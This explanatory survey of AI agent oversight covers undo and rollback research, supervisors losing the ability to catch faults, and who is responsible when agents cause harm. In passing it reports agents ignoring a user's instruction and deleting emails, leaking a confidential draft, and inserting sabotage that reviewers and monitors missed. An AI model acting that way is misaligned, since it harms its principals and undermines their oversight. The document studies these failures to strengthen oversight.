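Zhai and colleagues tested their rule on StreamBench, which has three tasks of 12 to 15 steps each: planning an event, arranging travel and publishing a report. Partway through each run, the user changed the request, for example by tightening the budget or dropping a requirement. The main experiment had 1,008 runs with the model DeepSeek-V3. A separate language model scored the results from 1 to 5.

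| Response to the change | Quality | Wasted steps | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to before the earliest conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 | 27.6 |
| Undo everything and start again | 3.17 | 11.41 | 30.2 |
| Carry on with the new request, undoing nothing | 2.78 | 0 | 28.2 |
| Ignore the change | 1.99 | 0 | 22.9 |
| Know the final request from the start | 3.79 | 0 | 18.0 |

A full restart wasted 14.6 times as many steps as the rule, with no statistically significant difference in quality. But the rule reduced total steps by only 9% and used about 17% more tokens than restarting.

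The timing of the changes favoured the rule. Each change came right after the agent's first compensable or irreversible action and contradicted it, so there was usually only one step to undo. In simulations without a real language model, the rule wasted about 2.1 steps when the change came after all such actions, compared with 7.7 for a restart. Quality was then about the same whatever the system did, because so much could no longer be changed.

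Results were worse with smaller models. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the rule scored 2.07, below the 2.48 for a full restart and no better than the 2.08 for ignoring the change. The DeepSeek results are also inconsistent. Carrying on without undoing anything scored at least 2.78 at every reversibility ratio, and 3.70 at one of them, so the reported overall average of 2.78 can't be right. The rule's apparent advantage over carrying on is therefore less certain than its reduction in waste.

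All the tools were simulated, and the researchers supplied the label for each one, so the system never had to work out whether an action was reversible. That may be the hardest part in practice.

### What exact restoration requires

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tried to label real tools. They set three conditions for restoring something exactly:

- Someone has recorded the earlier state in full.
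- The principal can write that state back without another person's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

A change to a customer's account might meet the first condition because a log records every change, but fail the second if only the bank can reverse it. An action that fails any of the three conditions may still be compensable. Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes and suggest a policy for the agent in each.

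| Class | What the principal can recover | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing has changed | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | The exact earlier state | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | An acceptable equivalent at a known, limited cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | The earlier state, but only with a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
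| R4, irreversible | Neither the earlier state nor an equivalent | Never act autonomously |

Waghmare and Sufi's scheme puts any deliberate delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even if someone can delete the message later, whereas Zhai and colleagues class email as compensable. Each view suits a different kind of email. The host in Lisbon loses little by first receiving the wrong arrival time, because a correction repairs the false belief. But if the secretary agent from the earlier example sends out an unpublished manuscript, the harm is that the recipient has learned what is in it, and neither a correction nor a deletion can undo that.

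The R4 policy has the same drawback as requiring approval for every irreversible action, since the group leader would have to approve each outgoing email. She can authorise some R4 actions in advance, such as confirming meetings, but only because they do little harm.

A policy based on reversibility still produces permission prompts. Waghmare and Sufi applied their default policy, which asks about every action in R2 to R4, to recordings of 1,209 ordinary agent runs. It would have asked 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. Of the 770 runs that originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a prompt.

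### Restoring a copy can destroy later work

Restoring a saved copy of a file can undo an agent's edit, but it also erases any changes other people have made since the copy was saved. Suppose the harness saves a report at 10:00, the agent changes its first paragraph at 10:05, and a colleague rewrites the third paragraph at 10:20. Restoring the 10:00 copy removes both the agent's mistake and the colleague's work.

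Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways to undo an agent's edit to a file that a colleague may have changed since. The first restored the whole saved copy, which erased the later work every time. The second restored the copy only if nobody had touched the file since the agent's edit, and otherwise left everything as it was, including the agent's mistake. The third, which worked best, compared the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version. It removed the agent's change and kept the colleague's if they were in separate paragraphs, and left the decision to a person if both had changed the same line.

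Trying to undo an agent's action erased other people's work in other tools too. In one database test, the agent created a table and someone later added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to exactly its earlier state, so a simple check would have counted the rollback as successful, but the new row was gone. In Git, a version control program, a colleague saved a change after the agent had saved one. Undoing the latest change removed the colleague's work from the project's history and left the agent's in place. A rollback test therefore needs to check both that the mistake is gone and that everyone else's later work is still there.

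### Labels for 536 tools

Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. They put 62.1% of the tools in R0, 21.5% in R4 and 16.4% in the three classes in between. More than half of the tools that change anything are in R4. These percentages cover the tools available, not how often agents use them.

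The labels are uncertain. AI helped draft them, and Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools with AI assistance, giving ratings for 148. Of these ratings, 75 matched the draft labels, 67 were higher (harder to undo) and 6 were lower. For 139 of the tools, an AI system proposed the rating and Sufi approved it in a batch. The review therefore isn't an independent check, and neither set of labels can be used to establish whether the other is correct.

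The disagreement was greatest in the middle classes. The review's classification matched the label for 28 of the 34 sampled R0 tools and 30 of the 34 R4 tools, but only 1 of the 31 R1 tools. The sample deliberately overrepresented the middle classes, so weighting each class by its share of the registry would raise the overall match from 51% to about 74%. The R1 result still matters because R1 is the class in which an agent may make changes first and tell the principal afterwards.

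A single label for an action like "close tab" can also be right in some settings and wrong in others. Waghmare and Sufi typed unsaved text into a web page, closed the tab and reopened it. Text in a simple box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, while text in a more elaborate editor was lost in all three browsers.

### Few systems can roll back

Researchers have studied how agents store and use information much more than how they recover from mistakes. Ding and colleagues examined 435 works on agents with lasting memory and related systems. Of these, 269 dealt with retrieving information and 200 with writing it, but only 27 offered a rollback mechanism. None reported how often recovery from corrupted memory succeeded or what resources it required.

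The 27 include systems that restore the agent's own memory, compensate for a half-finished task or undo an effect on the outside world. The last kind, which principals probably need most, is even rarer. The count is an estimate for one area of research and doesn't measure how many products have an undo button. But Ding and colleagues searched specifically for work on rollback, so they probably missed little of it in that area.

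One system that compensates automatically is RAC, from Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*. It builds on sagas, a database technique from 1987 that splits a long transaction into small ones and pairs each with an action that offsets it. A developer of a saga normally knows the order of steps in advance, whereas an agent chooses its steps as it goes. RAC therefore works from a record of what the agent did:

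1. It logs every tool call with its inputs and results.
2. If a call fails, it tries again when the fault looks temporary, and otherwise looks for another tool that could do the job.
3. If that doesn't work, it goes through the log backwards and offsets each completed call. To cancel a flight, for example, it takes the booking reference from the logged result.
4. It adds a summary of what happened to the agent's memory, so that the agent can decide what to do next.

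The order in which actions are undone matters when later steps depend on earlier ones. An agent that created a folder and put a file in it may have to remove the file before it can remove the folder. The algorithm published by Zhai and colleagues starts with the earliest action, so it could fail in such cases.

RAC gets its pairs of actions from the developer, from the tool's own description or, if neither provides them, from a language model. In one test, an agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed, so it had to cancel the other two. RAC succeeded in two of three runs. A rival system that plans everything in advance succeeded once, and ordinary agents never did. With a more advanced model, GPT-5.4, every system failed all three runs. Three runs are too few to rank the systems, but they show that automatic compensation isn't yet dependable.

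RAC also has two important limits. A rollback undoes everything the agent has done, including steps that were fine. And if RAC can't find a compensating action for a tool, it assumes the tool has no side effects. Perera and colleagues chose this so that harmless actions such as printing text wouldn't cause errors, but an email tool with no "unsend" function would count as harmless too. Waghmare and Sufi assume the opposite and put unknown tools in R4, which is safer but leads to more prompts.

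RAC normally starts when it detects a failure. The secretary agent's refusals to students all went through without an error, so they wouldn't have triggered it unless someone had written a check for that pattern. A principal who stops or takes over an agent would also need a way to start the rollback by hand.

### Designing for reversal

A simple policy is to block any action the agent can't undo. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this in *POLAR*, on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. Their gate searches a handwritten catalogue for actions that would reverse the proposed one, and blocks the proposed action if it finds no good enough way to reverse it.

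Across six AI models and three businesses, the average task score rose with the gate in only 8 of 18 combinations. In the shop, the gate often blocked returns and exchanges, which are ordinary customer requests, and one model's score there fell from 0.46 to 0.21. The gate did help four of the six models with airline tasks. But in a separate test with one of them, a setting close to a ban on all changes did about as well, so the benefit may have come just from blocking more actions. The scores measure completed tasks, not how much harm the gate prevented.

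Making more actions recoverable is usually better than forbidding the ones that aren't. The most direct way is **saving the earlier state first**. In one test by Waghmare and Sufi, a database update took effect immediately, so the database's own rollback command could not undo it. When the harness had saved the old values first, it could restore them, provided nobody had changed the same row since. Their scheme treats an action as restorable only after confirming that the copy exists. The harness should also keep the copy where the agent can't delete it, or a single mistake could destroy both the data and the copy.

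Saving private files first does little for actions that affect other people. In the recordings of ordinary runs, it would have removed only one of the 1,904 approval requests.

**Delaying irreversible steps** helps more with such actions. The travel agent could have drafted the expense report and the email, looked up the trains, and only then bought the ticket. If the user had changed the date before the purchase, the change would not have led to a cancellation fee or confused the host. But the fare may rise or the last seat may sell while the agent waits, so it shouldn't always leave the purchase until the end.

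Only the action's effect needs to be delayed, so the agent can do other work in the meantime. The secretary agent could hold its refusals in an outbox for two hours. The group leader could then look through the batch, spot the pattern and withdraw the refusals to students before they are sent. Urgent replies would need a faster route, and the delay doesn't help if she never checks the outbox.

**Building reversal into tools** saves each agent from having to work out how to undo actions on its own. Zhai and colleagues suggest that developers add cancellation functions and make actions reversible by default. For example, an email service can keep deleted messages in a bin for 30 days, which would protect someone like Yue even if her agent ignored every instruction. Perera and colleagues let developers name the compensating tool in a tool's description, so that any agent using RAC can find it.

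Developers still have to test whether the reversal works. Waghmare and Sufi found that the documented way to undo a saved change in Git worked in ordinary cases. When the agent was partway through merging two versions of a project, the same command restored the files but lost the record that a merge was under way. A person checking only the files would have missed the loss.

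## Can supervisors stay able to notice trouble and step in?

Stopping an agent, redirecting it and undoing its work all depend on somebody noticing that something has gone wrong. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that agents, as companies now design them, weaken people's ability to notice problems. They write that "oversight degrades the overseer". The paper is a position paper with no experiment of its own, so the strength of its argument depends on the research it draws on, much of which concerns other technology.

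### Why the job is hard

Supervisors can miss trouble partly because agents produce text much faster than anyone can read it. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements of 34 to 47 tokens a second for coding agents, compared with about 5 for an adult reader. Reading everything still wouldn't be enough, because the reasons an agent gives may not be the ones that drove its actions. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

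A supervisor with the right information still has to judge it, and Mitchell and colleagues think current interfaces give little help. The user must decide whether each step is safe, correct and part of a sensible plan while also trying to get a job done. The agent usually presents a single proposal to accept or reject. People who see a proposal before forming their own view tend to agree with it (anchoring bias), and they often trust automated output even when it is wrong (automation bias).

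Another part of the argument is that people who stop doing a kind of work get worse at it, and so get worse at noticing when an agent does it badly. This loss of skill would be harder to fix, since a better interface can supply information but not expertise.

Mitchell and colleagues add that these effects could reinforce themselves. Developers train and evaluate AI systems partly on whether users approve of the results. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, and later users will look even less closely. This could happen without anyone intending it. The idea is plausible, but the paper doesn't show that it is happening with agents.

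### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers of industrial plants automate what they can and leave operators with the rest, which is mostly watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Taking over requires manual skill, and diagnosing the fault requires cognitive skill. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly with very few actions, while a beginner keeps overshooting. But physical skills deteriorate without use, and an operator who only watches gets no practice. Operators also have to take over when conditions are unusual, which is when they need the most skill. So automation can increase the amount of training operators need.

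Bainbridge also noted that operators at the time had learned by running plants by hand, and that later generations couldn't be expected to have the same skills. Many of the people who supervise coding agents today likewise learned to program before those agents existed. Experts might lose their skills, and beginners might never acquire them. These are separate risks with different evidence for each.

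### Do experts lose their skills?

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI software marks possible growths on the doctor's screen. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues examined how 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without the software, before and after the centres introduced it. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 unassisted procedures in the three months before and 22.4% of 648 in the three months after.

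That drop is large, but the study was not randomised, and the patients or the season could explain some of it. A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such decline. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The table shows how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm.

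| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first period and the last. This weakens the Polish result but doesn't refute it. The Norwegian trial wasn't randomised either, and its results for the experienced doctors are compatible with anything from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a growth to a 12% rise. The software also made no significant difference to these doctors while it was on, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

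In both studies, the doctors carried out every examination themselves and the AI only pointed things out, so neither study tested agents. A principal who delegates a whole task gives up much more practice, which could make the loss greater, but neither study can show whether it does.

### Do beginners acquire them?

The evidence about learning is stronger. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly assigned 52 programmers to work with or without an AI chat assistant on two tasks using Trio, a Python library none of them knew. On a quiz taken afterward without AI, the AI group scored an average of 4.15 points lower out of 27. They also hadn't finished the tasks significantly faster. The gap was widest on debugging questions, probably because the other group had run into more errors and had to resolve them. Finding errors is also a large part of supervising coding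 agents.

People's scores seemed to depend heavily on how they used the assistant. The four people who had it write all their code scored 39% on average, while the seven who asked it only about concepts scored 65%. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the gap may just reflect that more curious programmers learned more.

The experiment lasted about an hour and used a chat assistant built on GPT-4o, an old model. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with agents, because people don't even have to think about what to ask, but they didn't test this. Their study measured how well people learned something new, not whether they forgot what they already knew.

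Two other studies had similar results. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles did worse once that help was removed. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming contest site, from 2018 to 2025. Users who showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, except those linked to the teams for two elite competitions. The study is observational, but the exception suggests that some people use AI without letting it replace their own practice.

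### Confident and wrong

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether people notice faults in an agent's work. In the study, 36 people each used a coding agent for six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a fault that made the automatic checks fail in two, and had a silent fault that the checks didn't catch in the other two. Participants were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

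People found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent faults with a recorded outcome, or 39%. They rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where they missed the fault. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it.

Skill in Python seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. These results suggest that knowing how to do the work matters more than being used to agents, which fits the worry about fading skills. They are also mild evidence against an objection Mitchell and colleagues consider, that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines.

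A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. They fixed the silent fault in 12 of 24 tasks that came right after a task with a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 tasks involved only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

### Several agents at once

Waiting for an agent is boring, so many developers start another one. This makes good use of their time but divides their attention. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which *The supervision paradox* quotes, found that people check automated systems less when other tasks compete for their attention. Both experts and novices did this, and practice alone didn't fix it.

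Long and colleagues tested whether a better display would help. Their tool plans how to divide the work among agents and shows on a dashboard which agents have finished, have stalled or need an answer. Sixteen Microsoft developers worked on two sets of six small programming tasks, one set with the tool and one without.

| Measure | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.27 | 0.45 |
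| Most agents running at once | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Noticing when agents finish or need help (out of 7) | 3.6 | 6.2 |
| Feeling in control (out of 7) | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Success in redirecting agents (out of 7) | 3.9 | 4.1 |

The first three improvements were statistically significant and the last two weren't, though a study of 16 people could easily miss a modest gain in control. The ratings were also the developers' own. The developers didn't have to review the code, so the extra speed doesn't show that the work was good.

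The interviews suggest why control didn't improve much. Without the tool, developers had to work out what each agent was doing every time they switched windows, and some said this helped them remember the details. With the tool, they no longer had to, and one described "giving up my internal representation". Some of the tedious work the tool removed may have helped developers stay able to step in.

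An interface can also raise supervisors' confidence more than their accuracy. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people using a redesigned display found an agent's errors faster and felt more confident, but their judgements were not meaningfully more accurate.

Supervising many agents may be tiring as well. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) describes a survey of 1,488 US workers by Boston Consulting Group and the University of California, Riverside. Those using several AI tools or overseeing several agents were most at risk of mental fatigue. The workers reported their own fatigue, and those who run several agents may already have had more demanding jobs.

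### What might keep supervisors able

Mitchell and colleagues propose changing both the software and the supervisor's job. They think no single measure is enough and leave it to others to evaluate the combination.

| Remedy | Who would do it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Ask supervisors for their own view before showing the agent's | Developers | Prevent anchoring |
| Show related actions together as one batch | Developers | Make patterns visible and reduce fatigue |
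| Plant known errors in the agent's work | Developers or employers | Check whether supervisors are still looking |
| Have supervisors regularly do the work without AI | Employers | Maintain their skills |
| Enforce breaks and rotate people between tasks | Employers | Limit fatigue |
| Choose supervisors who don't benefit from approving | Employers | Remove a reason to approve by default |

Some of these measures have been tried outside agent supervision. The idea of first asking people for their own view comes from research on AI advice, although Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may dislike systems that make them rely on AI less. Anthropic essentially used planted errors to measure its testers' attention. To become more attentive, supervisors would presumably also need to be told what they missed. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people saw their results after the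 first three tasks, and the share of silent faults they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. The study had no group without feedback, so ordinary practice could explain the rise.

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested a period of manual work in a 1996 flight simulation, which Mitchell and colleagues cite. People monitored an automated engine display while doing other tasks. Some took over the engine task for ten minutes partway through, and they then caught significantly more failures of the automation. The result is encouraging because the manual period was so short, but it shows better attention within a session, not skills that last for years.

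A 2014 study by Casner and colleagues tested how well 16 airline pilots had kept their skills, using a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that automation normally did for them, such as keeping track of their position without a map display. Supervising an agent is almost entirely this kind of thinking, so programmers who supervise agents should probably practise diagnosing faults as well as writing code.

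Occasional practice may not be enough to maintain a skill. In the three months after AI was introduced, the Polish doctors still did an average of about 34 colonoscopies each without it, but their detection rate fell.

Practicing without the agent also uses some of the time that delegation saves. Suppose an agent triples a programmer's output, from one unit of work a day to three. A five-day week with the agent yields 15 units. If the programmer works unaided for one of those days, the week yields 13 units, which is 13% less. An employer might accept that loss to keep someone capable of catching an expensive mistake, but would reasonably want better evidence that the practice works.

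### Asking less of the supervisor

Another response is to accept that people can't watch closely and design systems that don't need them to. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) treats human attention as a scarce resource and recommends clear escalation triggers, with automated supervisors where human attention can't keep up. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives another reason not to depend on attention. Oversight can be overloaded long before any particular failure gets through, so the absence of failures doesn't show that people are still monitoring the system.

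Automated checks and preset limits don't get tired, but relying on them leads back to Bainbridge's irony. The checks handle the obvious cases and leave people the rare and confusing ones, which they have had less practice with. Anthropic's testers, for example, did worst on the dangerous commands that the automated check had missed. Checks that only warn people don't avoid the problem either. Long and colleagues cite a study of over 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage that a coding agent had inserted, and 56% accepted the malicious code even when a monitor warned them. A check that blocks the action depends much less on the supervisor, but it can only block what somebody has set it to look for.

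More reliable agents could reduce the total harm while making people even less likely to catch the remaining failures, because it is harder to stay alert for rarer ones. Some people expect better-aligned models to solve this problem, and they have a point, since watching an agent is worth less when it rarely fails. Mitchell and colleagues reply that no one has yet demonstrated such models, and that training on the approval of inattentive users could make matters worse.

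The two camps are closer than they sound, because Mitchell and colleagues also recommend automated checks and limits on autonomy. The camps disagree mainly about whether an organisation that has these safeguards can stop investing in its human supervisors.

### Stopping short of full autonomy

A stricter response is not to build some agents at all. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that the risks to people grow as users hand over more control. The most autonomous agent on their scale can write and run new code without constraints set by people. Their argument becomes stronger if supervisors lose the ability to step in, because a promise to keep a human in charge of such an agent would then mean very little.

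The proposal limits how autonomous agents can be, but it doesn't solve the problem of supervising agents within that limit. Most coding agents in use today work within permissions or a sandbox, so they aren't fully autonomous in this sense, yet their supervisors already miss faults. The limit would also rule out any good that fully autonomous agents could do, including where no competent supervisor is available.

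Low autonomy also doesn't rule out any particular kind of failure. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, sorted 695 reported incidents into 12 types and found every type at both low and high autonomy, though in different forms. They conclude that users need controls between full delegation and doing everything by hand.

Better evidence could favour one response over another. Investing in supervisors would look much more worthwhile if teams randomly assigned to several months of regular unaided practice then caught more planted faults than other teams. Relying on checks and limits would look safe enough if organisations that did so suffered little serious harm, including kinds they hadn't anticipated, and if careful human reviewers seldom found problems the checks had missed. The case for a ceiling on autonomy would be strongest if serious harm per task rose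 with autonomy even when agents had good limits and well-trained supervisors. The 695 incidents can't settle whether it does, because reports of failures don't show how many tasks went well.

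## Who is responsible when nobody chose the harmful action?

When an agent does damage that its supervisor missed, it can be hard to find anyone who intended it. The principal asked for something else, the developer never saw the task, and punishing a program achieves nothing. Philosophers have argued for two decades about whether anyone is responsible in such cases.

### The argument for a gap

Matthias (2004) named the problem in *The responsibility gap*. The argument starts with ordinary machines, for which responsibility is fairly easy to divide between maker and user. Someone who burns down their house while using a candle properly is responsible, because everybody knows what candles do. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles aren't supposed to explode. For more complicated machines, the operating manual tells the operator what the machine will do, which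 transfers control, and therefore responsibility, from the manufacturer to the operator.

Matthias thinks this division fails for machines that learn:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives.
2. A learning machine changes its own rules while it operates.
3. The manufacturer therefore can't predict what it will do in a particular situation, and no manual can tell the operator.
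4. So for some of the machine's actions, nobody has enough knowledge and control to be responsible.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office building. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had adjusted its own program since leaving the factory. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close.

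Step 2 doesn't quite fit most current agents, since the underlying model usually stays the same while the agent works. But step 3 still holds, because the agent's behaviour depends on whatever text it processes as it works. The weak point is the move from step 3 to step 4, because people who can't predict a particular action may still be able to predict that kind of action and prepare for it. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without properly advertising the dangers. He treats this as a separate matter, but it may be the one that the people harmed care about most.

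### More than one gap

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the phrase covers at least four different problems.

| Gap | What may be missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | A car crash that was avoidable, but that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain their actions to others | A doctor who can't tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis made with AI |
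| Public accountability | Officials who can explain their decisions to citizens | A government that relies on a private company's AI system |
| Active responsibility | People who see and act on their duty to prevent harm | Engineers who look only at the technical benefits |

Matthias's argument concerns culpability, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that gaps in culpability existed before learning machines. Large organisations can spread a decision over so many people that none of them is clearly at fault, which political theorists call the problem of many hands. AI adds more contributors and makes the outcome harder to foresee. For a self-driving car, they include the driver, the carmaker, its software suppliers, other drivers whose data the system uses, and the agencies that set standards and license drivers. Any of them might do something wrong and still have a legitimate excuse.

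This matters for practical reasons too. People who expect to escape blame have less reason to be careful, and victims are less likely to receive compensation. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also warn that people may look for a scapegoat.

### Blaming the nearest person

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can become a scapegoat, absorbing the blame and protecting the system and the organisations behind it. Elish compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Accounts stressed the operators' mistakes, although an indicator light had misled them about whether a valve was closed.

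The same accident can involve both a responsibility gap, which leaves too little blame overall, and a moral crumple zone, which puts too much blame on one person. This can happen if the designers and managers all have excuses and only the operator is left to blame.

Permission prompts put many people in this position. In Anthropic's experiment, professional testers approved 86% of the clearly dangerous commands they saw. If one of those commands had run at a real company, the log would have recorded an employee's approval, and investigators might have looked no further. But when most reviewers miss a danger, the design of the review deserves at least as much scrutiny as the person who approved the command.

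### Matching responsibility to control

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, translate the tracking and tracing conditions into four properties that engineers can design for:

- **A moral domain of operation.** Designers state explicitly in which morally significant situations the system ought to operate. A hammer can injure a person, but its proper use is hitting nails, and the limits of an AI system should likewise reflect what it ought to do as well as what it can do.
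- **Compatible representations.** The people and the AI system have suitable pictures of the situation, and these pictures fit together.
- **Responsibility in proportion to control.** The responsibility that a person carries matches their ability and authority to control the system.
- **Links to responsible people.** The system's actions connect explicitly to the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

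The third property protects most directly against moral crumple zones. A person can have either ability or authority without the other. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe a car that can complete a whole trip by itself, as its manufacturer advertises. The driver must still stay alert and take over when an alarm sounds. The driver has full authority to take the wheel, but may not be able to do so well after an hour of watching. The developer quoted earlier who "just uses" agents that another team set up may have the opposite problem, ability without authority.

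An organisation can correct such a mismatch by giving the person more control or by holding them less responsible. But responsibility should also reflect the control that a person or company could reasonably have kept. Otherwise, a company that carelessly kept no logs and gave its agent every password would be less responsible because it had less control.

### Answering without being at fault

Baum and colleagues start from duties that people have before anything goes wrong. A surgeon must guard against harm in the operating theatre, and a principal must guard against the kinds of harm that her agent could cause. She does this by writing, inspecting and revising the normative agenda. If harm happens anyway, her responsibility depends on whether her agenda and inspections were good enough for her role, not on whether she foresaw the particular email, since she delegated so that she wouldn't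 have to follow each one.

Suppose a research-group leader's secretary agent refuses a student's requests for a meeting, and the student asks the leader to account for the refusals. The leader first owes the student an answer, which is different from taking the blame. She might justify the refusals by showing that the agent was right to put other commitments first. She might offer an excuse, admitting that the agenda should have treated students differently but explaining why she couldn't have been expected to know. She might also deny that the agent caused the harm, or argue that her role didn't require her to prevent it. If she can give none of these replies, she can still acknowledge the harm and apologise. She is open to blame only if she can neither justify nor excuse what happened.

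Baum and colleagues call this answerability strict, by analogy with strict offences in law, because it holds even if the principal did nothing wrong. The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people can answer only for what reflects their own judgement. On this view, they must have had a chance to respond to the reasons against what they did, and they had no such chance if the harm was unforeseeable.

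Maximilian Kiener, one of the paper's co-authors, replies by distinguishing two kinds of opportunity to avoid harm: noticing the danger in the situation itself and holding back, or taking precautions earlier against that type of harm. The group leader may not have been able to foresee the exact exchange in which her agent exposed a confidential draft, but she knew that drafts can leak and could have restricted the agent's access before it started.

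This seems right for familiar types of harm, but a lot depends on how broadly one describes the type. One can easily foresee a leak, but not that it will happen through an old draft attached to a calendar invitation. If the harm is described broadly enough, almost everyone had an opportunity to prevent it. Baum and colleagues limit answerability to harms that the principal's role required her to guard against, which helps, although people can also disagree about the limits of a role.

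### Four kinds of failure

A principal may have to answer for a harm that someone else should have prevented. Baum and colleagues therefore sort failures by the stage at which they occur.

| Failure | What went wrong | Who is at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The agenda was incomplete or unsuitable for the job | The principal |
| Translation | The system couldn't turn the agenda into a form the agent could use | The provider |
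| Compliance | The agent didn't follow the agenda while it was running | The provider |
| Inspection | Nobody properly compared the agent's conduct with the agenda | The principal if she was careless, the provider if the system made inspection impractical |

If none of these failures occurred, the principal still owes an answer but is not to blame. Several parties can also owe a full answer for the same harm. Baum and colleagues reject the idea that responsibility is a fixed amount, so that more for the provider means less for the principal.

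A real failure can fit more than one row. The loss of Summer Yue's instruction to wait looks like a failure of compliance or translation, so the provider should answer for it. But Yue also gave the agent the right to delete her emails when she wanted only suggestions, which is a failure of specification. And the agent was an open-source program, so it isn't obvious whom a user should hold responsible.

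### Does this close the gap?

Strict answerability addresses the moral accountability gap better than the other three, because it guarantees that somebody owes an explanation. But that person may be unable to give one. The group leader, for example, may truthfully tell the student that she has no idea why the agent preferred journalists. Baum and colleagues say the student would still have a right to an answer. This position is principled, but it may leave the student with very little.

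The culpability gap remains. Baum and colleagues accept that if everybody took proper care, nobody deserves blame. A victim who wants someone condemned could fairly say that they have renamed the problem. But victims also want things other than blame, and people manage without it in other cases. Matthias gives the example of a remotely controlled Mars vehicle that falls into a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody is at fault, and society bears the cost.

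The effect on active responsibility could be considerable. A principal who knows she will have to answer no matter what happens has a reason to take precautions, and can't improve her position by knowing less. How strong that reason is depends on the consequences of a bad answer. Baum and colleagues leave liability and compensation open, so their account needs law or some other institution to back it up. Their account also doesn't cover institutions as principals, so it largely leaves out public accountability.

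So strict answerability makes the gap that Matthias described less important, though it doesn't fill it. People can be owed an explanation and better precautions even when nobody deserves blame.

### Is it fair to users who can't look inside?

Most users can't inspect the model behind their agent, and some can't see a full log of what it did. Holding users answerable may seem to create another moral crumple zone, where they have to answer for things the provider should answer for.

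Baum and colleagues have a partial reply. They want organisations to postpone using high-risk agents that nobody can properly oversee, so a principal who uses one anyway must answer for that decision. This is reasonable for a hospital or a bank, which can hire experts and refuse a product. It is harsher on an employee whose manager chose the agent, or on a small business that relied on the provider's assurances.

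It is fair to ask users why they used an agent for the job, which permissions they gave it and what they checked afterwards, because any user can answer those questions. It would be unfair to ask them why the model produced a particular command. The provider should explain that, and should give the user the records needed to show where the failure lay. Otherwise, a user who suspects that the agent didn't follow instructions can't prove it, and the failure will look like the result of careless instructions.

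### Nine seconds at PocketOS

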